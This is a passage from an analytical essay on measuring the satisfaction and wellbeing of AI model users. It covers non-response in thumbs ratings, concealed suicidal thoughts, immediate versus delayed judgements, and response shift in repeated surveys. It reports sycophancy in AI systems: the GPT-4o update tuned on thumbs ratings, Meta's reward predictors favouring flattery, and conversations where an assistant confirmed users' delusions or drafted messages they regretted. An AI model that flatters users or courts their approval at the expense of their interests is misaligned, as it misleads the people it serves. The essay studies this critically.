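The other response is to bring in outside data, for example by choosing 200 silent users at random and making enough effort to get nearly all of them to answer. That takes far more work than counting clicks, so Morandi and Viswanathan tried an easier method. They took model replies that GPT-4 had already graded, 62% of them as good, hid the grades, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when a reply was bad. Based on the raw ratings, only 26% of replies were good. Reweighting by topic, which would suffice if ratings were missing at random within topics, raised the estimate only to 36%. Adding rough assumptions about response rates (a few per cent of satisfied users click, and dissatisfied users are a few times more likely to) raised it to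 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. That interval contains the true figure of 62%, but it is wide, and the assumptions were close to what the simulation had built in.

Morandi and Viswanathan say that any operator can get the necessary facts from its own feedback channel. This seems too optimistic, because a count of thumbs down depends on both how many users are unhappy and how readily unhappy users click. In the example above, their assumption that dissatisfied users click more often would raise the estimate from 91% to 96%, further from the true 80%.

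### Who stays silent

There is decent evidence that unhappy users say more while working on a task. *WildFeedback* (2024) found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn chatbot conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often end the conversation. When Nam and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over the developers' messages, it labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. This gave them more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons did, but about 92% of turns still had none.

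A programmer with broken code has a reason to complain, because complaining may get a better second attempt. Someone who followed bad advice about a marriage has no such reason, and may regret it weeks later but never tell the assistant. Unhappy users also leave. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to return in the next, with a correlation of 0.15. So k could easily be below 1 for a coding tool and above 1 for personal advice, and a company that applies one product's correction to the other could make its estimate worse.

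### People who stop answering

Surveys that follow people over time lose most of them quickly. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues, 2020) pooled data from eight American studies that ran entirely through smartphone apps, with 109,914 participants. The median participant stayed 5.5 days and completed tasks on two of them. Medians for the individual studies ranged from 2 to 26 days. The longest was for Brighten, a trial of apps for depression and the only one of the eight studies that paid participants.

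*Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults* (Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at who left Brighten, using a larger dataset that included a second round of the trial. Of 2,201 participants, 1,108 answered nothing after the initial questionnaires. Their average PHQ-9 score at the start was 14.4, against 13.9 for those who continued. That difference is statistically significant but too small to matter for most purposes. People whose scores had not fallen by at least 5 points stopped completing the PHQ-9 an average of 7.4 days sooner than people whose scores had.

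If people who aren't getting better leave first, the remaining answers exaggerate the improvement. Suppose 100 users start with a distress score of 14, then half fall to 8 and the rest don't change. The true average falls by 3 points. If 70% of the improved users and 50% of the others are still answering at the end, the observed average falls by 3.5. This error is modest, but the inflated first answers that Shrout and colleagues found also exaggerate improvement, so a company tracking its users' distress could see a decline from both causes at once.

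The 7.4-day figure probably overstates the effect, because Hamitouche and colleagues classified people by the change between their first and last scores. Someone who left in week two had little time to improve and was more likely to count as unimproved. The team acknowledges that some of these people may have improved after they stopped answering.

People who have the condition a study is about sometimes stay in it longer than people who don't. Pratap and colleagues found that they stayed a median of 13 days, against 6 for the others, perhaps because they cared more about the subject. But within a study of depression, the severely affected may still find the tasks hardest. In *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, which followed 614 people for up to two years, the least engaged group scored 4 points higher on the PHQ-8 than the most engaged. Of those who stopped answering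 the surveys after eight weeks, 44.6% kept sharing Fitbit data, for 42 weeks on average.

People may likewise keep talking to an assistant after they stop filling in its forms. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to read conversations instead, since only a minority of their AI therapy app's users complete the PHQ-9, and that minority isn't a random sample. But conversations have gaps too. In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) reports a study in which almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help. The rest may use an assistant every day for spreadsheets and never tell it how they feel.

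### Answers that hide something

False answers are harder to detect than skipped questions, which leave a visible gap. Psychologists call one common cause of false answers social desirability, the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. It distorts answers most when people have the most to hide. If users with mild distress report it accurately and users with severe distress also report it as mild, a company can't tell the two groups apart from their answers and will miss the users it most needs to notice.

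Suicidal thoughts are the best-studied case. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. An estimated 59% of those who died had not expressed such thoughts at the earlier assessment. In studies outside psychiatric care, nearly 80% had not.

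Those figures overestimate concealment. The studies that followed people forward did so for about nine years on average, so many people's suicidal thoughts may have begun long after the assessment. Most of the studies were also unclear about how suicidal thoughts had been assessed, so "not expressed" could include people nobody had asked.

A review of 22 studies by the psychologist Joseph Obegi used a much shorter interval. It found that roughly half of the people who died by suicide, and 30% of those who attempted it, had denied suicidal thoughts in the preceding week or month, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). Even a week leaves time for thoughts to return. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* defends asking on the related grounds that the severity of a person's intent varies, so a denial can be true on the day and out of date soon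 afterwards.

Wording also accounts for some denials. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* asked 1,570 people, most of whom had a history of suicidal thoughts, whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. Of the 332 who said no, 46 (14%) endorsed a statement expressing an active suicidal thought in the next question, so they weren't hiding it. They may not have regarded the thought as serious.

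Better evidence of concealment comes from asking the same people twice. In one study in Obegi's review, nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of the thoughts may have passed by then, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large change. Obegi says patients fear being shamed, accused of seeking attention, or sent to hospital.

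An assistant should take a disclosure seriously, but it should not be much reassured when a user discloses nothing. OpenAI's weekly estimate of users who show signs of suicidal planning misses those who say nothing about it, and may also include many false alarms because such planning is rare.

### Whether people tell a machine more

The contrast between the app and the telephone suggests that people are more candid with a machine. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites several older studies suggesting that people may be more forthcoming on sensitive topics in automated surveys they complete alone than in interviews with a person. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) cites a 2014 paper titled *It's only a computer: Virtual humans increase willingness to disclose*.

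Unlike an interviewer, though, a web form has no face or voice and doesn't react, and nobody is waiting for the answer. A conversational assistant lacks some of these advantages. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Rhim and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. People can therefore disclose more without being more accurate, because they can still choose what makes them look good.

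Recent tests with AI interviewers mostly measure how people feel about the interviewer, which doesn't show whether they answer truthfully. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with the AI as with a human. Only six people in the second round, and none in the first, said they were more comfortable with the AI. These answers came from follow-up surveys, which people who disliked the call may well have skipped. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated the AI interviewer above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality.

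*InterviewPlayground* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that talking to a machine removes inhibition. It examined the eight transcripts for each AI interviewer in which people had felt least comfortable, along with transcripts from simulated participants. In both sets, participants who disclosed little were especially uncomfortable when the interviewer asked for detail about a sensitive topic, such as discrimination. The sample is small and deliberately extreme, but greater candour with machines would matter most for reserved people.

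A convincing test would randomly assign people to a human or a language model, ask both groups about something that records can confirm, and compare how many tell the truth. Even if people were clearly more truthful with the language model, the result might not carry over to a commercial assistant. Research participants usually know that their answers go to a study, while a ChatGPT user may know that the assistant keeps memories and that OpenAI can alert a trusted contact. Someone who fears an overreaction from a doctor could fear one from the company too. If flagged conversations fell after a company announced such alerts, the count alone would not show whether fewer users were in distress or fewer were willing to say so.

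## Ratings given in the moment and judgements made later

Even if every user rated every reply honestly, the ratings would come within seconds or minutes of the reply. The nurse clicks thumbs up on Tuesday because the email reads well. By Friday she may know that her manager found it abrupt, or that it got her the night off, but she gave her rating before she could know either.

This delay is the basis of an argument against training assistants on users' ratings:

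1. A system tuned on immediate ratings comes to produce whatever people rate highly at once.
2. People's immediate ratings can differ from their own later judgement.
3. Their later judgement is a better guide to what is in their interest.
4. So tuning on immediate ratings can work against the people who give them.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, say that current training methods are based on the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that immediate ratings work well when people can judge success at once, as with working code, but worry about using them for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals.

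### What tuning on ratings selects for

The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal can therefore change a model's behaviour partly by weakening the others.

OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users who had tried it, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had used immediate approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so measuring approval before release was unlikely to reveal a bias that came from training on it.

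After two days of monitoring the launch, including user feedback, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, so some kinds of feedback may have helped expose the problem. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is decent evidence for the first premise, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

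*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, such as whether they would give it a thumbs up or write again within ten minutes. These two predictions agreed well with the team's main reward model, which learned from annotators' comparisons of replies. The team still judged predicted reactions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because it found four biases in them.

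Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to click thumbs up at the end of a chat, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to favour flattery. The model can also give too much weight to how satisfied the user sounded earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

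The remaining bias comes from differences between activities. Romantic role-play and image generation, for example, attract different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a predictor can look informative just by scoring one activity higher, without having learned anything about quality. Suppose both activities receive the same number of ratings, and 90% are thumbs up for role-play compared with 60% for image generation. Given a random thumbs-up conversation and a random thumbs-down one, a predictor that ignores the replies and scores role-play higher will rank the pair correctly 48% of the time and incorrectly 8% of the time, with ties in the rest.

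All of these biases can occur without users changing their minds. Someone who clicks thumbs up at the end of a chat may be just as pleased a week later, and the mistake is to treat the assistant's farewell as the reason for the rating. Tuning on ratings can therefore go wrong even if the second premise is false. Asking for the rating a few days later would not solve this problem, because the company would still have to work out which replies had earned it.

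Meta also found that training can push too hard on a reward model. The reward model preferred version 12's replies in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement fell when real users tried that version. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team then capped the win rate at 65% for later versions and used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate training examples. However, Meta measured success by engagement in seven-day tests. Version 12 shows that a reward model's scores can fail to match what users do over a week, but a week's engagement is itself far from a measure of what was good for them.

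### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

Companies rarely see what happens after a conversation, so the second premise is hard to test. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for warning signs in the conversations themselves. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

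Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead to one of these outcomes. This potential is severe for distorted beliefs when an assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, for distorted value judgements when a user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance, and for distorted actions when a user hands over decisions in many areas of life.

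To estimate how common this was, the team analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. According to Anthropic's summary, roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. At these rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

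More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A conversation that a human rated mild and the model rated moderate would count as a success, even though the team's analysis of user ratings uses the boundary between mild and moderate as its cutoff.

For that analysis, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the sample average. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

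The team also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted, then come back to write things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in transcripts with signs of distorted actions or value judgements.

Anthropic describes this as a reversal in which users rate such exchanges favourably in the moment but poorly once they appear to have acted on them. But the study compared different conversations and did not ask anyone to rate the same one twice. The signs used to identify users who had acted also often included expressions of regret, so low ratings from that group were almost guaranteed.

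The study shows that some people regret what an assistant helped them do, and that their ratings can reflect this if they return. We can't tell from it how many of the satisfied users would later change their minds. In the December sample, signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because people who regret sending a message may never tell the assistant.

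The above-average ratings also have innocent explanations. Having an AI write a difficult message can be sensible, and a user may like a complete script because it is a good one. Meta found that people rate concrete answers more readily than clarifying questions, and this tendency could produce the same pattern. Because each rating applied to a whole conversation, a user may have liked something other than the part that worried the researchers. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that first asked what they wanted to say. As with any thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the people who chose to rate may differ from those who didn't.

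Sharma and colleagues ran a more controlled test of what such preferences do in training. Developers often use a preference model, which is trained on people's comparisons of answers to score new ones. The team wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies and sampled 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply that a standard preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these replies. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher, their share of the picked replies should have risen as the sets grew, but it did not change substantially.

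Anthropic had trained that preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so its scores reflected more than approval alone. The result weakens any direct inference from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to how a trained assistant will behave. But it is only mildly reassuring, because a preference model that neither rewards nor penalises such replies won't train them away. The model that graded the replies also sometimes labelled similar ones differently for no apparent reason.

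### Asking the same people again

Testing the second premise directly requires asking the same person twice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension, BITE, to do this. BITE prompted people to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon after it ended. If they later opened a Gmail message on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel, it showed them the original exchange and prompted them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

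Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 of 182 recorded conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart. Many ratings stayed the same, but most of those that changed became less favourable:

| What people rated | Ratings that fell | Ratings that rose | Average change (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | −0.28 |
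| Clarity | 29 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | +0.21 |

Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent, but the p-value was 0.068, presumably because the test allowed for how few people gave the ratings.

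The method may also have encouraged people to lower their ratings, because asking whether someone would rate a conversation differently suggests that they might have reason to. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed them. The arrival of an email also did not show that anyone had acted on the advice. Homework was the subject of 69% of the recorded conversations. The study is a very weak measure of how often people change their minds.

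The paper's interviews are more useful for understanding why ratings change. One participant confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, until one of them explained that the policy had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy. In both cases, new information seems to have mattered more than the passage of time.

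Experiments on sycophancy address a related question, whether the answers people like are good for them. Sharma and colleagues summarise work from 2023 as finding that language models tend to favour answers that users rate highly over answers that are true. Anderson and colleagues report that, in more recent experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and reduced their intentions to help others. People who discussed a real conflict with such a model were less willing to repair the relationship. Randomised trials of sustained AI use, including one on personal advice by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, found no clear long-term benefit to wellbeing, although people readily followed the advice.

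These findings are evidence of a gap between what people like and what serves them, but weaker evidence that people will notice it. Someone who has become more dependent on a flattering assistant may keep rating it highly, and someone convinced by a conversation that they were entirely right in a quarrel has little reason to regret that conversation.

### Whether the later judgement is better

The usual argument for trusting later judgement is that people know more by then. On Friday the nurse knows how her manager reacted, and she is no longer simply relieved to have finished the email. This argument holds when later events correct the first judgement, as they did with the repealed policy.

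In the sample of rated Claude conversations, those with signs that users had adopted false beliefs were the exception to the pattern of regret, with an above-average share of thumbs up. In these conversations, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some appeared to have ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most expressed continued belief. Signs of adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, more than twice the rate for distorted actions. Because a rating covers the whole conversation, some users may have rated it before they acted, but there is little sign that acting on a false belief leads people to doubt it.

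A company that replaced immediate ratings with delayed ones would therefore mainly catch errors that lead to visible failures, such as a confusing recipe or a message that started an argument. It would be much less likely to learn that the assistant had persuaded a user that a neighbour was spying on them, because that user might still be grateful a year later.

Later judgements have biases too. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we could have predicted it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was partly luck. If the nurse's manager refuses the swap because two colleagues have called in sick, the nurse may decide that the email was badly worded. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their participants' revised ratings came from better judgement, changed expectations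 or hindsight.

Outcome bias does less damage in large randomised comparisons. Suppose requests written by one version of an assistant succeed 70% of the time and those written by another succeed 60% of the time. Users who judge purely by the result will correctly favour the first version on average. But their ratings would mislead a company that compared ratings across topics, because advice about divorce would look worse than advice about holidays, however good it was.

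A delayed thumbs rating also doesn't measure the size of the consequences. Some financial advice might leave 95% of users slightly better off and ruin the other 5%, while a more cautious alternative would leave 90% slightly better off and 10% slightly worse off. Even if everyone waited a year and rated their own result accurately, the riskier advice would get more thumbs up.

Later judgements also depend on when the person is asked. Someone might resent frank advice after two days and be glad of it after a year, though their standards may have changed by then. Some benefits are meant to be brief. If the nurse can't sleep and an assistant keeps her company at three in the morning, her immediate rating may be the best evidence of whether it helped, because a month later she may barely remember the conversation.

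Later judgement is therefore better when a person has learned something relevant and still remembers what the assistant contributed. This claim is narrower than the argument's third premise.

Even where that narrower claim holds, delayed judgements are hard to use in training. Denton and colleagues point out that many other things affect a person's life over the same period, so it is hard to trace a later improvement to a model's behaviour. Delayed feedback is also sparse, and Anderson and colleagues warn that training tends to favour whatever signal is plentiful. Developers of recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, moved from maximising clicks to maximising "long-term value", but according to Denton and colleagues they mostly measured that value by whether users stayed and kept engaging. People can also stay because they have become dependent. OpenAI's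 promise to weight long-term satisfaction could fail in the same way if the company measured satisfaction by continued use.

### When tuning on ratings harms users

The conclusion says only that tuning on immediate ratings can work against users. A simple model shows what would have to be true for it to do so. Let v be how much a reply benefits the user and p how much extra immediate appeal it has, for instance because it flatters them. The immediate rating is

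r = v + p.

If training makes highly rated replies slightly more common, the average benefit moves in the same direction as the covariance between benefit and rating (whether the two rise and fall together):

cov(v, r) = σᵥ² + ρσᵥσₚ

Here σᵥ and σₚ are the standard deviations of benefit and extra appeal among the replies the model might give, and ρ is the correlation between the two. Training makes replies worse for users only if this covariance is negative, which requires

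ρ < −σᵥ/σₚ.

Tuning on ratings harms users only if extra appeal varies more than benefit and the two are strongly negatively correlated, since a correlation can't go below −1. Suppose σᵥ is 1 and σₚ is 2. With a correlation of −0.7, the covariance between ratings and benefit is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so tuning harms users. With a correlation of −0.3, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so tuning still helps them, though less than it would if ratings measured only benefit. If extra appeal and benefit are unrelated, tuning always helps.

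This fits the distinction that Anderson and colleagues draw. Replies to a programming question differ greatly in whether the code works, and users can often check, so the rating mostly reflects benefit. Replies to someone describing a quarrel may differ more in how pleasant they are to read, and the most useful one may be unwelcome. None of the studies here estimates these correlations, so we don't know how often real assistants meet the condition for harm. The formula also describes only small steps in training. When training pushes further, the relation between a score and what it stands for can break down, as Meta's version 12 illustrates.

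Conversations about relationships provide some evidence of the conflict. Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with 15% on average in other areas of personal guidance. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic therefore used its written account of how Claude should behave, rather than users' approval, to judge replies in its training scenarios on relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against that account. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance, although other changes between the models may have contributed.

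Grading against a written standard avoids the bias of immediate ratings, but it lets a company decide what good advice is. Users may reasonably disagree with the company. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings they found could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode in which users choose whether the assistant should carry out their requests, think with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to justify its disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This protects the user's choice, but developers would still need to find out whether the mode helped. Anthropic says transcripts can't show how people acted on Claude's guidance, and suggests interviewing users afterwards.

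## Response shift: when a person's own scale changes meaning

Interviewing users months later or giving them the same survey twice shows how they have changed only if their answers mean the same thing both times. Suppose the nurse rates her tiredness 6 out of 10 in March. Over the summer, three colleagues leave and she works double shifts for weeks. In September she is exactly as tired as she was in March, but she picks 4 because she now knows how much more tired she can get. A company comparing the two answers would conclude that she was sleeping better.

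Response shift is psychologists' term for a change over time in what a person's answers mean, caused by changes in the person's standards, priorities or definitions. Collecting more answers reduces noise but doesn't remove response shift. Neither does comparing a person's answers with their earlier ones, although that does correct for stable habits such as always answering a little too high. Response shift is most likely after something important has happened to people, which is often when a company most wants to know how they have changed.

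### Three ways a scale can change

Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the idea to two groups of researchers who reached it separately in the 1970s. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, who studied change in organisations, described two ways the meaning of a person's scale can change between surveys. People may stretch or compress parts of the scale (beta change) or come to understand the subject differently (gamma change).

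George Howard and colleagues, working in education, coined the term "response shift" in 1979 to explain why participants in a programme designed to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards. In interviews, though, the participants described the programme as beneficial. Howard's team suggested that the participants' internal standards had changed. Presumably they had learned to recognise dogmatism and now saw more of it in themselves.

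The idea later spread to medicine, where some patients with life-threatening illnesses reported a stable or even improving quality of life. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz combined the earlier definitions into one with three parts. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard, as when the nurse's tiredness rating went from 6 to 4. Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of a construct matters to the person. If the nurse's mother falls ill, the nurse may start to judge her life more by time with family and less by pay. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the construct includes. The nurse may once have taken "good at my job" to mean what she could do unaided, and later include what she can do with an assistant's help.

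Researchers came to use the term differently, so Vanier and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. They defined response shift as occurring whenever change in the construct researchers intend to measure doesn't fully explain the change in people's scores. Random noise doesn't count, because response shift is systematic. In their model, recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation are possible causes of response shift rather than types of it.

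Vanier and colleagues add that questions asking for an evaluation are especially vulnerable to response shift. The answer to "How difficult is it to walk up a flight of stairs?" depends on what a person regards as difficult. If she is asked how many flights she climbed yesterday, a change in that standard affects her answer much less.

### Asking people to re-rate the past

Howard's remedy was the then-test. At the end of a programme, people rate how they are now and then immediately rate how they were before it began. Both ratings should be based on the same standard, because people make them minutes apart.

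Suppose the nurse takes a course on writing clear patient notes. She rates her writing 7 before the course and 7 after it, so the course seems to have done nothing. When she re-rates her earlier writing, however, she gives it 5. The three answers give:

- observed change: 7 − 7 = 0
- change by her present standard: 7 − 5 = 2
- shift in her standard: 5 − 7 = −2

On this reading, she improved by 2 points, but her standard rose by just as much and hid the gain.

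The then-test needs only one question and would be easy to add to an in-app survey. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the appropriate method for single-item measures.

Its weakness is that it relies on memory. People don't keep a record of how well they wrote last spring, so they may work backwards from how well they write now, using a belief about how much they have changed. Psychologists call this belief an implicit theory of change. Someone who has just given up six weekends for a course expects to have improved, so they may remember their old writing as worse than it was. The nurse could give the same ratings of 7, 7 and 5 even if the course had taught her nothing.

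A company could find out which explanation is right from a blind assessment of notes she wrote before and after the course, but not from further analysis of those three numbers. With that assessment, it would hardly need her ratings.

### Splitting the change in an average

Frans Oort proposed a method in 2005 that doesn't ask people to remember anything. It uses a questionnaire with several items and the equation from earlier (answer = starting point + sensitivity × true level + noise), but allows the starting point τ and the sensitivity λ to differ between occasions. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be a group's average true level before and after. Noise averages out, so the change in the group's average answer to one item is

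(τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₂ + λ₁(κ₂ − κ₁).

The change in a person's reported score is the sum of three terms: the change in starting point, the change in sensitivity multiplied by the later true level, and the original sensitivity multiplied by the true change. Only the last term reflects the change a company wants to know about.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) explains how researchers interpret the other terms. A changed starting point indicates recalibration that affects everyone alike. A changed sensitivity indicates reprioritisation, because the item now follows the overall construct more or less closely. If the sensitivity changes to or from zero, the item has left or joined the construct, which indicates reconceptualisation. A change in the noise around an item can indicate recalibration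 that differs across the scale.

Suppose a group's true wellbeing rises by half a standard deviation, from 0 to 0.5. On one item, the starting point falls from 6.5 to 5.5 and the sensitivity rises from 1.5 to 2. The average answer then changes by −1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + (1.5 × 0.5) = 0. It stays at 6.5, so anyone looking only at that item would miss the improvement.

The model detects such a shift by comparing answers across questions. If answers to seven questions about wellbeing improve and answers to the eighth don't, the model can attribute the difference to a shift in the eighth question's meaning. This works only if some of the questions have kept their meaning.

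Suppose instead that people become stricter about everything at once, so that each item's starting point falls by c times its sensitivity. The expected answer to every item becomes

τ − cλ + λη = τ + λ(η − c),

which is exactly what the model would expect if everyone's true level had fallen by c. People who have become harder on themselves across the board therefore look like people who have got worse, however many questions or respondents the survey has.

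The model can also produce the opposite error, a false sign of response shift, because sensitivities and starting points can change for other reasons. For example, a survey might move from paper to a phone, or an item might suit summer better than winter. Vanier and colleagues warn that such tests detect patterns that response shift could cause but that may have other causes.

Carlier and colleagues applied the method to 206 psychiatric outpatients in the Netherlands, who rated 37 symptoms before treatment and again about 19 weeks later, during or after it. Total distress fell from 66.7 to 57.3. They found reconceptualisation in questions about mood and reprioritisation in questions about physical and cognitive complaints, but no recalibration. Therapy could plausibly cause these changes, since patients learn which of their problems are related.

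But the basic model, which sorted the symptoms into seven groups, fit the pre-treatment answers poorly. It scored 0.87 on a standard index of fit, below the team's cutoff of 0.95, so some of the apparent shifts may reflect a poor model. The study also had no untreated group, so it couldn't show that therapy caused the changes.

### How often researchers find it, and how large it is

Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 quantitative studies published before 2021, of which 130 (87%) found at least one response shift. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the studies ran an average of 32 tests each. With 32 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, a study would have an 81% chance of finding at least one response shift even if none existed.

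Of 4,868 individual tests, 793 (16%) found a shift, about three times what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

| Method | Tests for recalibration | Share finding it | Tests for reprioritisation or reconceptualisation | Share finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then-test | 1,004 | 39% | – | – |
| Factor models | 986 | 16% | 2,153 | 4% |
| All methods, including others | 2,085 | 28% | 2,783 | 8% |

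The right-hand columns combine reprioritisation and reconceptualisation and include a few shifts of unknown type. An earlier review by Tolulope Sajobi and colleagues, which Sawatzky and colleagues summarise, counted the first two separately. Among 96 studies that found response shift, 82 reported recalibration, 20 reprioritisation and four reconceptualisation.

Of the two main methods for detecting recalibration, the then-test finds it more often, as one would expect from their weaknesses. The then-test counts faulty memories as changed standards, while factor models miss any change that affects all items alike. The true rate could well lie between the two estimates, 16% and 39%, though the gap may also reflect differences in the questionnaires and patients studied.

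The 4% rate from factor models for changes in priorities or definitions is no higher than false alarms alone would produce at a 5% cut-off, although some researchers use stricter cut-offs. But these models look for changes across a whole group, so they can miss people who shift in opposite directions. In other methods, researchers ask each person to name and weight the areas of life that matter most to them, then ask again later. Across eight studies of this kind, 68% of respondents changed their areas or weights enough to count as having shifted. Some of that must be noise, since a person asked twice in one afternoon might not name the same five areas.

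Recalibration was typically small, with a median of 0.22 standard deviations both with the then-test and with factor models. The median for reprioritisation or reconceptualisation in factor models was 0.10. On a 0 to 10 question with a standard deviation of 2, a recalibration of 0.22 is 0.44 points, far less than the 3 points one user's answer has to change to stand out from noise. But Carlier's patients improved by only 0.45 standard deviations in total. A typical recalibration could account for half of an improvement that size, or could have hidden a third of a true improvement of 0.67.

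The figure for factor models is probably too high for questionnaires in general, because researchers reported enough detail to calculate an effect size for only 111 factor-model tests, and 95% of those had found a shift, compared with 8% of all factor-model tests. Selective reporting matters much less for the then-test, since effect sizes were available for 929 of its 1,004 tests. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were ill. Only nine of the 150 studies covered people without a medical condition, and the median recalibration in those nine was 0.23.

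### Life satisfaction across decades

Americans' average reported happiness has risen little since the 1950s, although their incomes have grown much higher. Economists have argued about why for fifty years. People may judge their lives by the standards of their own time, so a 7 in 2000 could represent a better life than a 7 in 1955.

The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik applied what amounts to a then-test to a whole country in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025). They combined people's ratings of their present and past lives from old American surveys. After correcting for changes in how people used the scale, they concluded that Americans' wellbeing had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. They also suggest that rescaling explains why Ukrainians now report life satisfaction similar to what they reported before the war.

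Their earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), interpreted the same kind of gap as a failure of memory. It compared how satisfied people remembered being with what they had reported at the time. On average, people underrated their past satisfaction and so overstated their improvement. Happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, while unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had worsened.

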